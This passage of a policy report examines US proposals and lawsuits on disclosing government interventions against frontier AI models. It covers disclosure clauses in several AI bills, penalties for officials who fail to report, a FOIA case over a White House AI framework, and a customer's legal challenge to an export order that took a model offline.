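The bill does require officials to publish some of their decisions. They would have to write regulations under the ordinary federal procedure, which means publishing a draft, taking comments and explaining the final version. The first regulations would be due within 180 days after the bill becomes law. By contrast, only invited companies saw the framework under Executive Order 14409. However, the ordinary procedure has exceptions for foreign affairs and urgent cases, and officials might use them for AI.

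A new under secretary would also have to review the bill's coverage thresholds, such as 10²⁶ training operations, at least every two years and publish on the Commerce Department's website whether an increase was warranted and why. That would partly answer De Mooy's question about what makes a model covered. But AI changes a lot in two years, and neither this clause nor the rulemaking clause requires a notice about any particular model.

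The July bill also included emergency orders. PolicyRisk reports that violating one could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, up to ten years in prison. Under Duffield's draft jawboning bill, an official who failed to report a request would face a civil penalty of at most $10,000. The difference is partly because companies can afford far larger fines than individuals, but it also reflects how little attention Congress has paid to officials who don't report requests.

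Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had released an outline on 19 November in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers developers' obligations and officials' power to stop them, but does not mention any duty on officials to publish their decisions.

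The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. General administrative law already requires agencies to briefly explain a refusal to the applicant, unless Congress exempts them, as it has for export controls. But customers and competitors may never see that explanation.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. A disclosure duty must take effect on the same day as the power it covers. If it started with those other measures, officials could issue emergency orders for a year and a half before they had to explain them.

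Each bill would create government decisions that need their own disclosure clause.

| Bill | Decision by officials | What they should disclose | To whom and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Blocking a dangerous model | Office, model, legal power, effect and general reason | The public, within two business days |
| MONITOR Act | Approving or refusing a release | Result, conditions and number of days taken | The public, within two business days; undecided cases to overseers every month |
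| SAFE AI Act draft | Halting a model, or limiting how fast a developer's capabilities grow | Existence and purpose of the order; exact limits only where safe | The public, within two business days; sealed details to overseers on the same day |
| Great American AI Act draft | Evaluating a model through CAISI | Summary of the result, and any outside instruction to change it | The public when the model launches; the instruction to an inspector the next day |

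The usual exception for security delays would apply to these public deadlines. The full record should go to the special inspector, and the exception would not apply to its next-day filing deadline.

### Making silence costly

The most direct penalty for a missing notice is for the restriction to expire. Congress tried something similar with ordinary regulations in a 1996 law, which prevents a new federal rule from taking effect until the agency has sent it to both houses and the Government Accountability Office. But agencies have enforced many rules they never sent, and most courts have decided that the law doesn't let them intervene. An expiry clause for AI would therefore need to give someone the power to declare that a restriction had ended.

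Officials can also avoid a deadline by redefining the event that triggers it. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must generally end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya didn't amount to hostilities. Officials could similarly call a request to delay a model "feedback", so the deadline should apply whatever label they use.

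Letting a restriction expire is the most dangerous possible penalty, because a model that helps people attack hospitals could be released just because an official forgot to file a form. A restriction should therefore lapse only if officials fail to give the inspector even a sealed record. They would never have to publish a secret to keep a restriction in force.

A missing record is also a fairer reason to end a restriction than an unfinished test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal to let developers launch if CAISI missed its testing deadline, because the rule's strength would depend on the centre's staffing. Testing a model can take weeks of skilled work, whereas recording who made a request, and when, should take a few minutes. Officials could still evade expiry by letting a restriction lapse and issuing an identical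 one, so the new restriction should count as a continuation and keep the original deadlines.

Telling an inspector and Congress about a missed deadline is much safer, since they can receive secrets. But they can ignore the notice, or officials can fail to pass it on. In August 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general found a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence should have sent it to Congress within seven days, but the Justice Department advised that the complaint didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it more than three weeks late. The office running the AI register should send its alerts automatically, without needing a political official's approval.

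Some delays in publication will be justified, and an official should be able to approve them by waiver. A public log would show how often officials grant these waivers. Each entry could give the office, the date, the rule waived and the expiry date, without naming the model. The log should date each entry automatically, because several ethics waivers that the White House released in 2017 had no date or signature, and readers couldn't tell whether officials had written them before or after the conduct they excused. If an entry would still reveal an unannounced model, the inspector could approve a delay of up to 90 days in posting it.

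Cutting an agency's funds can easily punish the wrong people. Taking a tenth of CAISI's $10 million budget would leave it with fewer testers and would not affect Cairncross's office. Congress has sometimes targeted the responsible office instead. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon supplied several overdue documents and video of military strikes on boats. A similar freeze would embarrass the head of an office that failed to report and would pose little danger to security, as long as it exempted emergency travel. Officials might avoid the freeze by having another agency pay for their travel, so the law would have to ban that too.

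Under a sunset clause, the government's power to restrict models would end on a set date unless Congress renewed it. Before voting, members could look at how often officials had reported late. But a useful power could lapse if Congress failed to agree. Officials may also continue the restrictions under another law. When the main export control law lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Congress should therefore attach the disclosure duty to any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use, and give the duty no expiry date.

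All these penalties depend on someone discovering the failure to report, and if the contact was a private phone call, that person may have to be a whistleblower. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that whistleblower protections deserved its attention, but left those protections out of their minimum demands for an AI law. The draft Great American AI Act includes such protections, according to DLA Piper.

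Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report danger or lawbreaking. An engineer who reveals that the White House asked for a two-week delay may be reporting neither. Congress should explicitly protect government and company employees who report a missing record. The protection should cover reports made through a secure channel to an inspector, the GAO or a committee, so that nobody has to give attack code to a journalist to be heard. It should also cover the loss of a security clearance, because an agency can end a tester's career by revoking their clearance without formally firing them.

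### A missed deadline, day by day

The strongest combination would use alerts and the public log immediately, freeze travel money if reports were still missing, and keep expiry as a last resort. Whistleblower protection would apply throughout, and Congress would see the full history when it voted on whether to renew the power.

Suppose the invented Larch case goes differently. On Monday 2 March the Office of the National Cyber Director asks Larch to limit its new model to 40 organisations, but nobody in the office files a record. Once the register sends an alert, the office has two business days to file. If it doesn't, the request lapses, and no official may penalise Larch for launching. A different official, confirmed by the Senate, can extend the request once, for seven days, by giving the inspector a written finding of danger.

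| Date | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | The filing deadline passes | None yet, because nobody outside knows about the request |
| Monday 9 March | Larch publishes its launch-day statement, which has no register number | The register alerts the inspector, the GAO, and the chairs and senior minority members of the responsible committees; the public log shows an unmatched report |
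| Wednesday 11 March | The office still hasn't filed; a government tester tells the inspector that the model found serious unpatched flaws | The inspector alerts the head of CISA, who extends the request to 18 March; the office's travel money stops |
| Tuesday 17 March | The office files its record, two weeks late | The request stays in force |
| Wednesday 18 March | The office publishes its notice | Travel money resumes; the log permanently shows the delay |

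Without the extension, the request would have lapsed on 11 March, three weeks before Borealis patched the most dangerous flaws in its pump software. Larch might have waited anyway, because a developer can still use its own judgement after the government's pressure ends, but a more reckless developer could have launched the next day.

If the office had still filed nothing by 18 March, the request would have lapsed permanently. Officials who thought the danger was real would then have needed a legal order, which required its own notice and the signature of someone who had not ignored the first deadline.

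## Using information requests and lawsuits to obtain the records

When neither officials nor developers report an intervention, outsiders can request the government's records or challenge the decision in court. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), almost anyone can ask a federal agency for records, and if the requester sues, the agency must justify to a judge anything it withholds. FOIA covers both White House offices that reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6: the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the national cyber director. It doesn't cover AI companies, the National Security Council or the president's closest advisers, and it doesn't require officials to answer questions or document phone calls.

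### From request to lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, four days after a White House official said the AI framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to those two offices, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Treasury. It asked for the text, participants and legal authority of both the framework and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, according to its *Complaint* (2026).

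An agency normally has 20 business days to decide what it will release. A requester whose main activity is informing the public can ask for faster treatment of an urgent matter, and the agency must rule on that request within ten calendar days. On the tenth day, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not reply in time. The Office of Science and Technology Policy told Protect Democracy to deliver its request by other means, and Protect Democracy did so on 25 August.

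The Office of the National Cyber Director did not propose its rules for handling requests until March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows that it received 13 requests and processed 110 between April and June, but still had a backlog of 144.

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in Washington on 1 September. The 20-business-day response deadline was not until 4 September, so the strongest part of its case was that three agencies had refused or ignored its request for faster processing. Its claim against the science office was weaker because that office had received the redelivered request only a week earlier.

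Protect Democracy (2026) also sought a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before the case is decided. It asked for the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to produce the records, or their reasons for withholding them, by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases but cites several. Judges set deadlines for records on warrantless wiretapping in 2006 and on the census in 2020 because the records would have lost most of their value after the congressional hearings or the count ended. Protect Democracy argued that each new model was being reviewed under rules that nobody outside could examine in time. Congress also had to decide soon whether to extend the legal protections for companies that share information with Gold Eagle.

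Such an injunction makes an agency work faster, but it doesn't settle whether the agency may keep the records secret. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the Gold Eagle terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

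### The index of withheld records

The government replied on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, and withheld all 30 records it had found. Protect Democracy posted the reply on its website, including the list of withheld records. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case in which a court objected that requesters had to argue about documents they had never seen. In it, an agency must describe each record and name the exemption it relies on. Bot Mutiny summarises the entries.

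| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government offered the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. But the draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order, and an unsigned draft can't authorise anything. Either officials never wrote down a legal basis for the two programmes, or they didn't find it when they searched.

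No entry describes the terms for joining Gold Eagle, although the White House had announced in July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of software flaws. Another agency may hold the terms, or companies may have joined without any. Protect Democracy can challenge the agencies' search as well as the exemptions, and they would then have to show that they looked wherever the records were likely to be.

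### Whether officials can withhold the framework

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. On 3 August, a White House official discussing the framework told Axios that unclassified "things" need not be broadcast, which suggests that it was unclassified then. Officials may have classified it later, but once someone has requested a document, the 2009 executive order on classification allows this only if the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official directs it, one document at a time. The government should therefore have to tell the court who classified the framework and when.

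The same executive order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified. If they followed it, the framework's seven pages already show which paragraphs they consider classified. The government would then find it hard to argue, at least under Exemption 1, that it cannot separate those paragraphs from the rest.

Protect Democracy's position has weaknesses too. Courts treat information as officially released only if the government has disclosed that specific information on the record. An unnamed official's remark about the framework's status reveals nothing about its contents. Protect Democracy also wrote in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information, so if a judge accepts that some paragraphs are classified, the group will have trouble asking for them.

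Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows officials to keep secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with it. Officials wrote the framework for companies, so the law seems unlikely to cover it unless the text repeats a company's warning.

Exemption 5 covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government claims three privileges under it, and Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't match them to particular records. The first, the deliberative process privilege, protects advice given before a decision so that officials can argue freely. It shouldn't protect a finished policy. Forlini described the version that companies reviewed on 4 August as the "current draft", but the White House had said the day before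 that the framework was complete.

Sharing the framework with companies also weakens the government's case for withholding it under Exemption 5, which covers only documents within or between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to papers that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own claims to scarce water. AI developers have at least as much at stake in the rules for their own products. Showing them a document should also defeat most claims that it is privileged as confidential legal advice. This would not affect the draft executive order unless officials showed them that too.

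The government's best argument is the third privilege, which protects communications with the president and close advisers. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, repeated that this privilege "applies to documents in their entirety" and can cover final ones. If the privilege applies to the framework, officials don't have to release even the harmless parts.

The appeals court accepted that a document an agency sends to the president's office may be privileged. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, therefore oversimplified when he told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". But the court's case concerned plans that agencies had sent to the White House, whereas officials gave the framework to companies outside the government. In 2013 a district judge in Washington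 ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the White House had distributed it widely among agencies. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but officials have shared the framework further than the White House shared that directive.

### The rule against secret law

The judge in the 2013 case warned that withholding the directive would amount to governing by "secret law", meaning rules that officials apply but the public can't read. FOIA requires agencies to publish the policies they adopt, and staff instructions that affect the public, without waiting for a request. The Supreme Court relied partly on that duty in 1975 when it ruled in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* that Exemption 5 doesn't protect memos explaining an agency's final decisions.

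A voluntary framework can work like any other agency's rulebook if reviewers use it to decide which models to examine and how a developer must store them. The government can argue that the framework isn't law because no company has to take part, but it would still control how officials treat the companies that do.

This argument is much less useful against the other exemptions. A properly classified policy can stay secret no matter how often officials apply it, so Protect Democracy has to defeat the Exemption 1 claim first, or at least limit it to a few paragraphs.

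Legal advice is also harder to obtain than the policy. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold an opinion about the FBI's access to telephone records, because the office that wrote it could advise the FBI but not set its policy. The draft executive order, which reportedly contains a discussion with the same office about legal authority, will probably stay secret for similar reasons. The public could then read the rules of the review without learning why officials thought they had the power to make them.

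### Whether officials can withhold the partners' names

For the 28 messages, the government also relies on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else. It argues that it drew the partner lists from the labs' customer lists. Companies do usually keep their customer lists private, and some customers would not want attackers to know that they have a powerful hacking model.

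But the fact that officials approved a customer did not come from the customer or the lab. In 2010, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use Exemption 4 to withhold the names of banks it had given emergency loans during the 2008 financial crisis. The court reasoned that the loans were the Fed's own actions, not information obtained from the banks. A court could treat a decision to clear a company for early access the same way. The exemption would still cover the customers that a lab proposed and officials rejected.

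If officials claim that the messages are classified, the judge should ask how they sent them. Officials who sent the partners' names to a lab's ordinary email accounts would struggle to convince the judge that the names were classified at the time. Their case is much better if they used a secure system and sent the names to people with security clearances.

Officials may be able to release most of a message even if they keep the names secret. If a message reads, "We have no objection to these 12 organisations receiving the model on Monday," they could black out the attached list and release the sentence. This would show that they were reviewing individual customers and how many they had approved. The number might reveal something sensitive if the list is very short, but is unlikely to if the list has 100 names.

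### What a judge can do

The judge can settle many of these disputes by reading the records privately (in camera inspection), and could read these 60 pages in an afternoon. Congress gave judges the power to inspect classified records this way in 1974, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked it.

Judges in Washington rarely overrule officials on national security. They usually accept a sworn explanation if it is reasonably detailed and sounds "logical" or "plausible", and no other evidence contradicts it. Some deference is sensible, because a judge can't easily tell what a foreign intelligence service would learn from a document. But a judge doesn't need intelligence expertise to find out when officials classified the framework, or to recognize a paragraph that only tells companies where to send paperwork. The White House's August statement is also the kind of contrary evidence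 that can justify closer review.

A judge who finds that officials have withheld too much can order them to release the segregable information, which is whatever remains after the exempt parts are removed. Officials can withhold even exempt information only if they can foresee harm from releasing it or a law forbids its release. Protect Democracy can most realistically hope to get the framework with some paragraphs blacked out and a set of messages with most of the names removed. It is more likely to get the framework than a complete partner list, because the framework contains fewer of other parties' secrets.

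The documents Bot Mutiny had reviewed by 6 November included no court ruling on the exemptions. If Protect Democracy wins, the government can appeal, and courts usually let it withhold the records during an appeal because publication is irreversible.

### Legion LegalTech's challenge to the June order

A FOIA suit can produce records, but it can't overturn the decision they describe. Someone harmed by the decision must challenge it directly. Legion LegalTech, an American company, did so on 23 June, 11 days after Lutnick's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

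To have standing, Legion must trace its injury to the government. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had built its platform on Fable and had a "contractual right and license" to use it. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* adds that Legion employs Canadians who work from Canada, and that its complaint calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

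The government could reply that its order restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone else. A similar argument defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case about social media posts. Legion's position is much stronger because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, and Lutnick reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive that taking the models offline was the goal. The order also covered the Canadian staff directly, as foreign nationals. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would find it harder to show who was responsible, because OpenAI called that arrangement voluntary.

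Legion argues that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers under the 2018 export control law. There are good reasons to doubt that using a model remotely is an export, but Legion needs more than the better reading of the law because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which most people use to challenge federal agencies. Legion must probably show that the department plainly exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025, meaning that it rarely succeeds.

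The exemption also affects disclosure. In an ordinary challenge, the agency has to give the court the records behind its decision. Lin could compare the Pentagon's written rationale for blacklisting Anthropic with the dates of its actions, and saw that officials had written the rationale late. A judge hearing Legion's case might never receive similar records on Fable.

### Free speech and AI models

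Legion also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", according to a Harvard Law Review essay. A law on emergency economic powers bars the president from using those powers to restrict such materials, which include books and films. The essay describes the export regulations as lacking this limit. However, section 1754(b) of the 2018 export control law includes the same limit, except for controls that the commerce secretary finds necessary on certain security grounds. Legion's argument is therefore stronger than the essay suggests, although the department would probably rely on the exception.

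A First Amendment claim could start from the public's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An AI model's answers can inform people too, but courts haven't settled whether they count as protected speech. The government would argue that it was restricting a hacking tool, not ideas. A customer could reply that the order also stopped lawyers from using Fable to summarise contracts, so it restricted far more than the danger required.

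### Whether withdrawing the order ended the case

Lutnick withdrew the last controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. A court must dismiss a case as moot when no order it could make would help the plaintiff. Legion no longer needed an injunction to get Fable back, and cancelling a withdrawn order would not restore the weeks it had lost. Legion could seek money, but the government is immune from many such claims.

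However, the government can't end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing. It must show that it isn't reasonably likely to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the FBI had taken a man off its No Fly List and said it wouldn't relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the FBI had not ruled out listing him again for the same reasons. The Commerce Department expressly kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement, which makes it difficult for the government to argue that the dispute is over.

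Judges sometimes accept the government's assurances. In June 2026, a judge in Washington refused to block a proposed $1.8 billion government fund because he "must take the government at its word" that the fund was dead, according to Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead*. The Commerce Department gave no such assurance about its power over AI models. On the published facts, Legion's request for a ruling on that power should have survived the withdrawal, even though its request for an emergency injunction no longer served a purpose.

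An older export case shows how long the question can stay open. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. He won in the lower courts, but the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. In 2003, almost nine years after he sued, a judge dismissed the rest of the case because the government had said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

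Parties other than customers could also sue. Anthropic had the clearest standing to challenge the June order but chose to negotiate. A developer disputing a finding that Executive Order 14409 covers its model would have a weaker basis for a challenge because, as Wilson Sonsini points out, the record is classified and the order contains no standard for the finding. A company that officials left off an access list would have to rely on the Constitution or another law, since the executive order gives it no rights.

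### How late the records arrive

Lutnick's controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. If someone had filed a FOIA request on the first day of either, the model would have been on general sale before the agency's first deadline. Most agencies take longer than the law allows. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Americans filed a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and the backlog also reached a record. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

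Lawsuits over important secrets often take years. Bloomberg asked for the Federal Reserve's lending records in 2008 and got them in March 2011. Reporters and the American Civil Liberties Union began asking in 2010 for the government's legal justification for killing an American citizen with a drone. They received a redacted memo in June 2014, after an appeals court found that officials had already discussed too much of its reasoning in public to keep it secret. In 2022, three departments withheld their entire plans on voting access, according to the district court's ruling in *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023). The D.C. Circuit didn't rule on the appeal until January 2025.

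Lawsuits are therefore better suited to obtaining standing rules than records of single decisions. If a judge orders the release of most of the framework in 2028 and officials are still using it, developers can prepare for their next review and Congress can change the rules. The names of companies that got a model two years earlier would mainly help people looking for favouritism.

The index of withheld records comes sooner and can be useful by itself. Within three months of Protect Democracy's request, the public knew which records the agencies had found, so the next requester can ask for them by name. That requester could also ask for the invitation list for the 4 August meeting and the version of the framework that officials showed there. An invitation list contains no legal advice or hacking methods, and the companies at the meeting have already seen that version of the framework.
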